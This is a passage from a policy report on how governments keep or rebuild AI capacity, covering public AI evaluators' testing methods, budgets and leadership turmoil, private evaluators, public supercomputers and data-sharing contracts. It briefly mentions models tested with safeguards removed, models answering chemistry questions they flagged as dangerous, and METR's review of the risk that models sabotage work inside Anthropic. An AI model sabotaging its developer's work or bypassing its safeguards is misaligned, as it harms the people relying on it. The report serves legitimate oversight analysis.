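Preserved records made little visible difference in these four cases. OTA's reports survived, but the office did not return. Records matter much more when they are the capacity being preserved, as they were when Landsat returned to public control.

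One clear difference between NPL and OTA is that NPL had a political sponsor. Britain also created UK AISI quickly in 2023 with no earlier institute to revive, which suggests that strong backing can make up for the lack of one. But every successful restoration has a sponsor, since somebody had to approve it. Sponsorship therefore helps predict restoration only if an observer can identify the sponsor beforehand.

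Four cases cannot cover the 16 possible combinations of four conditions that can each be present or absent. They can disprove sweeping claims. NPL shows that a state can take a laboratory back without rival suppliers, and OTA shows that a surviving law and archive are not enough. But the four cases cannot show how much each condition contributes, especially since anyone judging whether a public core was adequate already knows the outcome. A better test would follow every laboratory transferred in a given period, whatever became of it. CentreForum's comparison of 17 laboratories came closest to this, but it measured value for money, not how hard each transfer would be to undo.

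## What public AI evaluators hold and what it would take to replace them

No government has yet closed a major AI evaluator and then tried to rebuild it, so any estimate of what rebuilding would take has to be based on how the existing evaluators work, what they spend and how long they took to set up.

### From access agreement to report

CAISI and UK AISI need a company's agreement to evaluate an unreleased model, because neither can force the company to hand it over. CAISI has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older ones to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. The agreements allow tests before and after release. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations,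 including some of unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov (2026).

Developers often give evaluators a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. A model's refusal to write attack code is weak evidence that it can't, and a criminal might find a way around the refusal. Evaluators who test the safeguards need to know how those safeguards work. UK AISI credits Anthropic and OpenAI with providing details of their safeguards and software tools that the public cannot see.

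The evaluators then choose their tests. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISSI jointly examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests of its hacking ability:

- ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 tasks based on recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. The most capable models gained full control in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 in none.
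- The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that has estimated the cost of CAISI's work, notes that evaluators have to experiment with scaffolding, the software and tools around a model, to get its best performance. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, guessed by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

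To compare models that took different tests, the evaluators use a method inspired by item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together. On the resulting scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so for a lead of Δ points:

odds ratio = 10^(Δ/400)

If one model solves a task half the time, a model 200 points ahead solves it about 76 percent of the time. A model 400 points ahead has ten times the odds of the first model and solves the task about 91 percent of the time. The method requires different models to take some of the same tests. Kimi K3's position on the scale was less certain than other models' because it depended on ExploitBench alone.

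A full assessment takes a few weeks. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, CAISI finished testing it on 8 July, and NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on 17 July. The 21-page report covers mathematics, software, science, hacking and safeguards. The assessment of Kimi K3 was narrower, but it appeared a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, so a report published before then can be more useful than a better one a month later.

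To answer questions about weapons, the evaluators also need classified knowledge and computers cleared to store it. CAISSI has little of either. It leads unclassified evaluations and works with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies on the rest, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In June 2026 an executive order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking ability.

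### CAISSI's unsettled record

The US government founded the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within NIST. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and serve as industry's main point of contact in government for AI testing (NIST, 2025). By October 2026 it had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The second change probably followed from President Trump's order that the executive branch say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026).

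Changes in leadership probably did more harm than changes of name. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science. Fall left after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head as well, according to Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*.

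The centre stopped publishing reports on its model reviews on or shortly before 9 June 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told it to pause them while the government carried out the executive order Trump had signed a week earlier. The centre was expected to keep testing models internally, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In a letter of 26 June, which gives the date of the Journal's report, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible.

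The halt was partial and temporary. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes three later assessments of Chinese models, the first published on 17 July, and guidance on responding to incidents during AI training and testing. On 24 November the centre published a draft on measuring uplift, the extra help a person gets from a model, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). An Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November therefore overstated the halt when it said that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

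None of the later assessments covers an American model, but this gap seems to predate the halt. The models named on NIST's list between the centre's first change of name and June 2026 are also Chinese. Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Secretary in August with a narrower complaint, that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He also asked about the missing director.

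Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Neither has clearly happened yet. The arrangement could still affect what the centre can do, because companies and foreign governments have less reason to cooperate if they distrust its findings.

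The centre has lost leaders and some freedom to publish, but it apparently still has a working team. Two people familiar with its work told Transformer in July that testing continued as before, under technical staff including Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI. The Associated Press mentions departures but gives no numbers.

### Why its budget is both $10 million and $15 million

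The Associated Press gives the centre's budget as $10 million a year, and IFP gives it as about $15 million. Both are right, because Congress provided up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year and IFP adds $5 million a year from a $10 million loan that the centre could spend over 2025 and 2026. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, a government fund for improving federal technology. The 2026 financial year ended on 30 September, so the lower figure is now the better guide unless Congress has added money or the centre has some of the loan left.

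IFP also estimated what the centre would need. A limited version, able to run basic tests on new American and foreign models, would cost $26 million a year, close to the $27 million that the White House requested for 2027. Carrying out everything in the administration's AI plan would cost up to $84 million:

| Work | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
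| Running evaluations and monitoring AI progress | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Management, other staff, computing, contracts and overheads | About $32 million |

Most of the money would pay for people. IFP sets computing at 8 percent of the cost of staff and overheads, or just under $6 million. It based its estimate on conversations with evaluation organisations and on staffing at UK AISI. The estimate may be high, because IFP wants the centre to grow. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to evaluation as Britain does. This comparison means little, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

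### How fast Britain built its institute

UK AISI is the best evidence of how quickly a state can create this capacity. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute has tested models since that month, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so Britain went from announcement to first evaluations in about seven months. The United States took longer. Its institute also dates from November 2023, and it published its first joint test with UK AISI of an unreleased model a year later.

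A first evaluation is a low standard, however. UK AISI needed two years of testing before it published its first analysis of trends, which covers hacking, biology, chemistry and software engineering. Its later *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent models with downloadable weights matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A government that hopes to prepare its hospitals and banks before dangerous abilities become freely available therefore has less time than it had a year ago. An institute founded in 2026 could have measured the present gap but would have had trouble showing that it had narrowed.

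UK AISI's current annual budget is probably between $80 million and $90 million. The Associated Press describes CAISI's $10 million budget as about one-eighth of UK AISI's, and Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's $15 million. Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff, which means it has nearly twice as much money per employee.

The extra money seems to produce results. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. But the companies chose which findings to credit, and American officials may have shared theirs privately, so the count is better evidence of a difference in visible work than of a difference in skill.

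#### Whether Britain could do it again at 2026 salaries

IFP's model uses a salary of $195,200 for each employee, or about $350,000 with other employment costs. At that rate, a team of 50 costs $17.5 million a year. If ten of the 50 would join only for $2 million each, close to what the best-paid 1 percent of AI researchers in American industry earned in 2021, the total would almost double to $34 million. That is still less than half of what Britain seems to spend on its institute now.

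A rich country could therefore afford to repeat the effort. Its own pay rules would be a bigger obstacle, since few civil services can pay a researcher several times as much as the minister in charge. IFP points out that CAISSI could use special appointments to pay senior researchers more than the normal federal ceiling, but these would not come near $2 million. A public evaluator has to find people who will accept much less than a company would pay them. How many will do so depends on whether the work seems important and the institute seems stable, so dismissing a director after four days probably made recruitment harder.

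Recruiters would find more experienced testers than in 2023, when hardly anyone had tested advanced models for a living. Companies, nonprofits and public institutes now employ people to do this. But the tests have become harder to run. A new team would have to build or borrow simulated networks and run models on them for long periods before it could match what the existing institutes do in a week.

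Britain also had favourable conditions in 2023. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, backed the project and was about to host the first international summit on AI safety, which gave companies a reason to be seen cooperating. Seven months is therefore closer to the best case than to a typical one. A reasonable guess is that a country with strong universities would need about a year to run basic tests again, and two or more to produce results that ministers and companies would rely on.

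Suppose CAISSI closed, and restoring it took two years at its annual budget of $15 million, or $30 million in total. If the delay caused no harm, keeping the centre open for another year would be worthwhile only if the chance of needing it exceeded 50 percent. If the delay caused $200 million of harm, the full cost of rebuilding would be $230 million and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, provided the centre's work was worth at least that much. The case for keeping an evaluator open therefore depends far more on the harm that could occur during those two years than on the cost of hiring a new team.

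### What private evaluators already do

There would be no two-year wait if private bodies could take over at once, and they already do much of the work. Carnegie Mellon built one of the main tests in the Kimi K3 assessment, and IFP assigns few of its hypothetical centre's staff to measuring models' general abilities because companies do that well.

Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses, has made one with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67 percent. The models usually answered even when they identified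 a question as possibly dangerous.

Scale had the capacity to build a good test, and the government knew which risks mattered and chose chemistry. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, says that the company could build such tests "over and over again" in any field the government cares about, but that officials must interpret the results and make the decisions. The first test took 20 months from the announcement of the partnership in February 2025, though later ones may go faster.

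METR, a research nonprofit, examines companies' models and their claims about safety. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it let METR read the model's full written reasoning, which ordinary users could not see. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report. That October, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models would sabotage work inside the company. METR agreed that the risk was very low but questioned parts of the argument. Reviews like these can be as thorough as a government's, and a nonprofit may criticise more freely than an agency that answers to the White House, but METR needs the companies' consent to carry them out.

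Private evaluators can supply public benchmarks, secret test questions, measurements of general ability and expert criticism. A government that bought all its evaluation from outside might lose little on standard tests that another team can repeat.

Conflicts of interest are harder to remove. In 2025 Meta, which develops advanced models, bought 49 percent of Scale. A rival developer might hesitate to give a company partly owned by Meta an unreleased model with its safeguards removed. It could give the same model to a government without helping a competitor. A contract can forbid Scale from sharing what it learns, but the rival would have to trust Scale to comply.

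Working with classified knowledge requires permission as well as skill. Private organisations can work with nuclear secrets, as those that run America's weapons laboratories do, but only because the state gives them clearance, supervises them and keeps control of the information. A company testing whether a model understood weapon design could not buy the answers on the open market. Even if all evaluations were done privately, the government would need officials who know what to ask and can check the results.

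Private bodies also lack legal authority, but in the United States so does CAISI. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it. CAISI appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the administration used export controls to take it offline, but the test seems to have had little influence on that decision. Replacing CAISI with a private evaluator would therefore leave the government with about as much power over companies as before. Replacing the European Commission's AI evaluators would reduce public power over companies, because the Commission can demand access to a model.

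### Which parts are hardest to replace

The table lists the parts roughly from easiest to hardest to replace. The sums come from IFP's model or the calculations above, and the times are rough judgements based on the cases described so far.

| Part | Money | Time | What a state may never get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | Almost none | Days | Nothing |
| Ordinary computing | Under $6 million a year for a large centre | Weeks or months | Nothing |
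| Secure computing | Modest if another agency has room, otherwise high | Months to years | Nothing |
| Secret test sets | Up to about $25 million a year, including work on standards | One to two years | The link to older scores, if nobody kept the questions |
| A working team | $18–34 million a year for 50 people | One to two years or more | Some unwritten skill |
| Developers' cooperation | Little | Impossible to predict | Early warnings from tests that nobody ran |
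| Classified weapons knowledge | Very high, mostly in other agencies' budgets | Decades | Lessons from nuclear tests, if the weapons laboratories lost them |
| Past results | Little to store | No wait would help | Results for models that no longer exist |

This order doesn't match what each item costs. Developers' cooperation costs a government almost nothing, but a company that has stopped cooperating may not resume with a new institute it doesn't know. Outsiders also may not notice when access gets worse. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a page describing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, a White House official later said that the administration had met the 1 August deadline for the voluntary review framework Trump ordered in June, but the White House would not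 say whether it planned to publish the framework.

Classified knowledge would be among the hardest parts to rebuild, but closing CAISI would barely affect it, because the weapons scientists work at the national laboratories and the NSA has its own hacking experts. The state would lose the people who connect these specialists with the AI companies. There are fewer of these people than specialists, and they would cost much less to replace, though their replacements would need security clearances as well as technical skill.

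Lost test results may be as hard to replace as the images missing from the Landsat archive, depending on the kind of model. Anyone can keep a copy of a model with downloadable weights, so an evaluator founded in 2030 could still test GLM-5.2. It could not test an early version of a closed American model unless the company had kept that version and agreed to share it, perhaps with the safeguards removed again. Most of CAISI's recent public assessments cover models that others could test later. Its unpublished tests of American models are much harder to replace, and the halt in publication makes it more important that the government keeps the records. Storing the questions, settings and full answers would cost very little compared with the salaries of the people who produced them.

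### Whether tests age too fast to be worth keeping

One reason to doubt that much would be lost is that AI tests soon become too easy. By the time of the Kimi K3 assessment, four closed models had already completed The Last Ones, and the two most reliable did so in six and seven of ten attempts. Once a model completes a test almost every time, evaluators can't use that test to tell whether its successor is better. IFP expects that tests can run "for many years" without major updates, which looks optimistic for hacking tests. If a collection of tests loses half its value each year, a government that closes its institute for two years loses only a quarter of the collection's original value through the closure, because the other three quarters would have been lost anyway.

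This argument is sound for individual questions, but the faster questions go out of date, the more an evaluator's value depends on the team that can write new ones. Rapid ageing therefore makes it more important to keep the people who wrote an old test set, even though it makes the test set itself less important to guard.

Old tests also stay useful after the best models have mastered them. For example, The Last Ones still separated Kimi K3 from GLM-5.2, which reached only step 11 on average. To keep scores on a common scale when a new test replaces an old one, evaluators have to run some of the same models on both. If an institute closes for two years and companies withdraw the models of that period, its successor may have no closed models that link the new scores to the old. Models with downloadable weights could provide a partial link, but they lag behind the most capable closed models,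 for which the record matters most.

### Whether AI tools make rebuilding cheap

AI may also reduce the cost of starting again. A model that can complete an attack that would take a human expert 20 hours can also write much of the software for a simulated network, propose questions and sort through the answers. IFP's cost model puts developing and running evaluations at $38.3 million a year. If AI tools halved that, they would save about $19 million of the $84 million, before any saving on overheads. With such tools, a new team would probably also produce useful tests sooner than UK AISI did in 2023.

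The savings from AI tools would come mostly in work that is already the easiest to buy. The tools cannot persuade a company to share an unreleased model or supply the results of a test that nobody ran in 2026. People still have to decide whether a test measures the danger it is meant to, and written methods help only partly. CAISI has begun to publish such methods, but NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

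Using AI to build the tests creates two problems. If an evaluator writes secret questions with a company's model on the company's computers, the company could in principle see them. A model may also overlook the same dangers when it writes a test as when it takes one. Evaluators can keep the questions secret by running downloadable models on their own machines, though these models are somewhat weaker. To catch what a model overlooks, they need to have experts check the questions, as Scale did for DualChem.

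Cheaper tools also make it cheaper to keep an evaluator open. In the earlier example, upkeep was $15 million, rebuilding cost $30 million and the harm from delay was $200 million, so the threshold was about 7 percent. If AI tools halve the costs of upkeep and rebuilding but not the harm from delay, the threshold falls to about 3.5 percent, which strengthens the case for keeping the centre. If they also halve the harm by shortening the wait, the threshold returns to about 7 percent. The tools weaken the case only if they reduce the combined cost of rebuilding and delay by a larger proportion than the cost of upkeep.

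## Public computing, data and models for AI research

Testing a finished model takes relatively few chips. Training one, or studying how training shapes a model's behaviour, takes many more. Several governments now provide scientists with computing, data and models for this work, though companies supply part of almost every programme.

### What states provide in late 2026

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers computing time, data and models that other organisations contribute. Jamison (2026) reports in *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* that NAIRR has supported more than 800 projects since its pilot began in 2024, with help from more than 25 companies and nonprofits. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre with the Texas Advanced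 Computing Center. According to UC San Diego's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (2026), the two centres will build a national portal, support users and turn parts of the pilot into permanent infrastructure. The award comes to $7 million a year and pays for coordination, so it will not buy a large computer. NSF has a separate $100 million programme for state and regional computing hubs.

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is much larger. President Trump ordered it in November 2025 to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, counts 278 projects in the first round and more than $5 billion in federal commitments. The programme's consortium has more than 340 members, including 157 companies and 142 universities. Microsoft has promised $60 million, about 1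 percent of the federal sum. $40 million of Microsoft's pledge is credit for its own cloud and AI services over three years.

The $5 billion pledge is partly a change in spending priorities. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an executive order cannot itself provide new funding. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money will come from NASA, the National Science Foundation and other agencies, while total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. Some of the new AI capacity may therefore replace other public research.

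Both American programmes have roots in the Biden administration. In late 2024 Interconnects' *Saving the National AI Research Resource & my AI policy outlook* predicted that NAIRR would end by 1 January 2025 unless somebody acted, and it survived. Tech Policy Press notes that parts of the Genesis Mission resemble an Energy Department initiative from 2024. Public computing seems to survive a change of government fairly well, perhaps because it has users in many states and both parties want American science to lead.

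Europe has built large public supercomputers. The European Union and its member states buy them jointly through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, and the largest is JUPITER in Germany. By October 2025 EuroHPC had chosen 19 "AI factories", each offering access to a supercomputer and staff who help researchers and startups use it. Britain's Isambard-AI opened in July 2025, and Switzerland released a public language model, Apertus, that September.

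| | Owner and operator | Size | Cost | Private parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol, with government money | 5,448 AI chips | £225 million | Nvidia chips in a system built by HPE |
| JUPITER | EuroHPC owns it and the Jülich research centre runs it | About 24,000 AI chips | About €500 million | Nvidia chips in a system built by Eviden and ParTec |
| Apertus | Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre | Versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters | Perhaps $22 million of computing | The hardware that trained it |

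Training Apertus cost an estimated $22 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. Its developers used up to 4,096 chips, and running that many for 90 days takes about 8.8 million chip-hours. The estimate assumes a rent of $2.50 per chip-hour.

### How far ahead private computing is

In 2024 Princeton announced that it would buy 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the best available, the same week that Meta announced it would buy 350,000. Klyman and colleagues, who collected these figures, also report that Microsoft planned to have 1.8 million by the end of that year.

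Companies use many of their chips to serve customers, so comparing machines built for training is fairer. The company xAI was then training one model on 100,000 H100s, about 18 times as many chips as Isambard-AI has and four times as many as JUPITER. All three machines use chips of the same generation. If private and public computing have kept growing at the rates Epoch AI estimated, the private lead has since more than doubled.

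Researchers also have to share a public machine. If 100 projects divided Isambard-AI equally, each would have about 54 chips, still far more than the one to eight academics typically have. A single project using the whole machine could train a model like the larger Apertus in about ten weeks. Public computing on this scale is enough for serious experiments on medium-sized models but cannot match what the leading companies build.

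### Why a lost machine is easier to replace than its site

AI chips lose their value quickly because each new generation does more work for the same money and electricity. Suppose a given sum buys twice as much computing every two years. If a machine's chips cost C, the cost of buying the same computing power t years later is

C × 2^(−t/2)

A centre that spent £200 million on chips could therefore replace their computing power for £50 million after four years. If it had also spent £50 million on a building and a power connection, replacing those would still cost at least £50 million, so their share of the total replacement cost would rise from a fifth to a half. These figures are invented, and a chip shortage could keep prices high for a while. They also cover only the computing power the centre used to have, and keeping up with private companies would cost far more.

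A large computing site needs a grid connection and skilled operators as well as money. The machine uses as much power as a small town, and a new connection can take years where the grid is crowded. If a government gives up a connection, another user may take it. The operators have to keep thousands of chips working on one task. One faulty chip can stop a training run, and operators learn to find such faults partly by dealing with earlier ones.

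In August 2024, Britain's new government shelved a planned £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, although the University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for it. Ministers revived the project in June 2025 with up to £750 million. They lost less than a year and could buy newer chips than originally planned. But the university still had the building and an experienced supercomputing centre, so this is weak evidence about what happens when a country loses those too.

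Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has divided responsibility for its new Lux supercomputer in the same way. The laboratory leases the machine but operates it and provides the data, space, power and cooling, its computing director told GovCIO Media & Research. When the lease ends, the laboratory can look for a newer machine and keep its staff and power supply. If its software ran well on only one supplier's chips, that supplier could exploit the dependence to demand better terms, but the laboratory would not have to build a new site. By contrast, a government that leases public land to a private data centre gives up the site.

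### Who may use federal scientific data

The national laboratories also hold results from experiments that no company has run. The order that began the Genesis Mission required the Department of Energy to write standard agreements for sharing data and models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes "Genesis Mission" to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. The department's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) contains the resulting templates. Laboratories and companies can negotiate changes, so the terms will differ between projects.

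Foreign organisations need a waiver to take part, and the department bars companies controlled by a few countries, including China and Russia. An American company that joins a project may use a laboratory's existing data for free, but only for that project. It may not put protected data into a commercial AI service unless the data's owner approves and the service is set not to train on it.

Each side owns what it develops alone, and both own what they develop together. The template has three options for fine-tuned models, which developers make by training an existing model further on specialised data:

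- Whoever does the training owns the new weights.
- The laboratory and the company own them jointly.
- The laboratory owns the model's design and training code, and the company owns the weights.

The last option is a less even split than it appears, because the weights contain what the model learned from the data. Without them, the laboratory would have to pay for the training again. The template reduces this risk by giving each side a free licence to use the other's part for the project and for government purposes.

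The parties also choose who may deploy the finished model. In one version, the company gets a permanent right to deploy it in the United States. The department and the laboratory may use and modify the model forever, but for two years after the project they may not distribute unpublished material outside the government and its contractors. In the other version, the department and the laboratory's operator get the right to deploy the model, and the company may keep using it but may not pass it on.

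None of these licences is exclusive, so the state keeps much more than it did when it gave EOSAT the sole right to sell Landsat images. However, under Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026), a company can keep new data and models confidential for up to five years, after which the government may publish them. A university group that wanted to check a model's results might have to wait until the model was obsolete. For open research, the contract instead gives the government unlimited rights at once.

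Under the same contract, the government's rights apply to data that the company has delivered. Officials who want to use a model later therefore need to make sure the company delivers the weights, training data and code, since a licence to a model is of little use if the only copy is on the company's computers.

### What the state cannot take back after training

Under the template, the laboratory can revoke its permission to use existing data, but a company with deployment rights to the resulting model holds them irrevocably. The department can therefore stop supplying data but cannot stop such a company from using a model it has already trained. Under an emergency exception in Fermilab's contract, all of a company's rights end immediately if its financial trouble creates an unmanageable risk that material will reach a hostile country.

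Even if a contract let the state demand its data back, the data's influence on a trained model would be hard to remove. Training adjusts billions of weights, and no single weight holds a particular experiment. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the disputed data. If the data was used only for fine-tuning, this can be cheap, because the developer can return to the version it started from. If the data went into the original training, the developer has to repeat that training in full. By the estimate above, that would cost about $22 million for Apertus. Klyman and colleagues give a figure of nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, a model Google trained in 2023.

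Apertus shows that it is much easier to exclude data before training a model than afterwards. Its developers removed pages from websites that had opted out of AI training, including pages collected before the owners objected. For people who later ask to have personal data removed, the developers offer a filter that blocks the data from the model's answers, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the filter.

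The company's staff will also remember which data were useful, and they may have used the model's answers to train other models. The template helps by requiring both sides to track where their data came from and keep training logs detailed enough to reproduce the results. With those logs and the data, a laboratory could find the models affected by a mistake or train its own version of the model. But the department's general rule requires recipients to keep project records for only three years after the final report, so a laboratory that may need them later should keep its own copies.

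A public laboratory that shares its data with a company can still study the data or license it to someone else. But the state permanently loses control over who has learned from it, along with some bargaining power. A company that has already trained models on 20 years of measurements has less reason to offer good terms for access to them again. The state loses less bargaining power if the laboratory keeps running experiments, because the company will want the new results.

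### Whether governments should build AI at all

Some advocates want the state to go further and offer a "public option", a government AI model that competes with private ones. Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues against one such proposal in *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He says the government would have to outbid the richest companies in the world for chips and engineers, and that "a government AI would be obsolete before it was finished". He also argues that politicians would influence where the data centres went and which sources the model treated as reliable.

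Lockwood has worked in government supercomputing and now works in the AI infrastructure business. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, he argues that hiring is the biggest obstacle to public AI, because besides competitive pay, experts want a clear mission and a good workplace, which a larger budget alone doesn't provide. He also points out that the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation have relied on contractors for decades and have served science well. Much of the software used to train AI is open source, so the government can already use it and help develop it.

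The spending figures support the critics. Klyman and colleagues estimate that the AI industry invested more than $340 billion worldwide in 2021, while US agencies gave academic AI research $1.5 billion. Even the $32 billion a year that a national commission recommended for all non-military AI work would have been less than a tenth of the industry's total. A state that tried to make a general-purpose model match the best private ones would probably fail, and use up money that could have paid for a great deal of research.

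Oak Ridge has a private operator and buys or leases computers from private firms, but the government owns the laboratory and decides its mission. Its success is a good argument against building everything inside the civil service, but it does not support selling the laboratory or relying entirely on companies' own facilities.

Supporters of public research should also take Nighohossian's worry about politics seriously. In July 2026 the administration was considering a rule that would let political appointees, instead of expert reviewers, choose which research proposals receive federal money. Thousands of scientists objected, according to Kovac, while the president's science adviser said that National Science Foundation awards would still be based on merit. Public money does not guarantee independence, though spreading it among universities and regional centres may help, since no single director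 then controls all the machines. A rule covering every federal grant would still affect them all.

Public computing can be useful even if the government does not build a chatbot. The blog Interconnects argues that NAIRR should help outsiders understand advanced models and test closed ones. It warns that if the government spent its AI money on training its own model, most of it would go to Nvidia and only a few people would gain the expertise. The blog's author had used NAIRR credits and found them useful, though the amount was small.

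Companies earn little from some useful research, such as work on languages that few of their customers speak. The developers of the language model Apertus trained it on more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, which about 60,000 people speak. They also published the code and the means to rebuild the training data. A researcher can therefore remove one kind of document from the data, retrain a small version of the model and measure how its behaviour changes. Leading companies rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders usually cannot do this with their models.

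Such experiments do not require the most capable model, which answers much of the objection about obsolescence. But some behaviour may appear only in the largest models. To study it, a government with a limited budget may do better to negotiate for access to the companies' models, because a public supercomputer is a poor substitute.

Companies could donate the computing instead, as they already do through NAIRR. Donated credits suit short projects and cost the public little. But Klyman and colleagues think that cheap computing from companies will not make up for universities lacking their own machines. A donor can let the credits expire, and researchers who have built their software around that company's cloud must then pay or move their work elsewhere. Researchers who need a company's donations for their next project may also hesitate to publish unfavorable findings about that company. A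 modest public machine avoids both problems for projects small enough to run on it.

### Which research assets are hardest to restore

The order below runs roughly from the easiest to restore to the hardest. The times and most of the costs are rough judgements.

| Asset | Money | Time | What a state may never get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud credits | The market price | Days or weeks | Nothing |
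| Chips for a machine like Isambard-AI | Up to about £200 million, usually falling | Months, if the site is ready and suppliers have stock | Nothing |
| A model like Apertus | About $22 million of computing, plus salaries | About a year with an experienced team | Nothing, if copies of the weights, code and data survive |
| A building with a large power connection | Tens of millions of pounds or more | Two years or more | The connection, if another user has taken it |
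| A team that can run large machines and train models | Several million pounds a year | One to three years | Some unwritten skill |
| Control of data that companies have trained on | The cost of retraining every affected model | Impossible to predict | Control over copies that nobody can trace |
| Records of unrepeatable experiments | Little to store | No wait would help | The records themselves |

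Chips are the largest upfront expense, but they are among the easiest assets to replace. A government could retire an old machine and lose little if it kept the site, the operators and the data. Published models are unusually safe from privatisation, because thousands of people may keep copies even if a later government sells its own. But Apertus, like any other model, will become outdated, and its successor will need people who know how to train it.

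The order of the table can differ between countries. Where there is spare electricity and an empty industrial building, a new site may take only months. If export controls prevent a country from buying advanced chips, they would belong in the bottom half of the table.

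## How states can preserve AI capacity

Some of the hardest things to restore, such as test records and small specialist teams, cost little to keep. States lose them mainly when nobody has the duty, the money or the legal right to keep them. No single policy provides all three. For example, a law can't stop researchers from leaving, and high salaries don't give a government the right to reuse a contractor's tests.

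| Instrument | Loss it guards against | Earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| A public core | The ability to direct and judge outside work | Good at the National Physical Laboratory |
| A law and steady money | Closure or slow decline | Poor when the money stopped, as at the Office of Technology Assessment |
| Contract terms | Tests, results and bargaining power | Poor in uranium enrichment, where the promises had loopholes |
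| Minimum upkeep | Working teams and unwritten skill | Mixed in the American nuclear weapons programme |
| Several separate bodies | Everything, if a single body fails | Good for Landsat, because foreign stations had kept copies |

### Keeping a public core

Britain's Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA) did most of the Ministry of Defence's research and tested its equipment. According to the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-Fourth Report*, the defence research budget fell by 40 percent in real terms between 1992 and 1998, and this put the agency's expertise at risk. In 1997 DERA's managers recommended either franchising the work to academic laboratories or selling part of the business, and pointed out that only a sale would raise much money. They did not highlight that they might profit from a sale themselves. The Public Accounts Committee found that the ministry had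 accepted their advice without an independent check.

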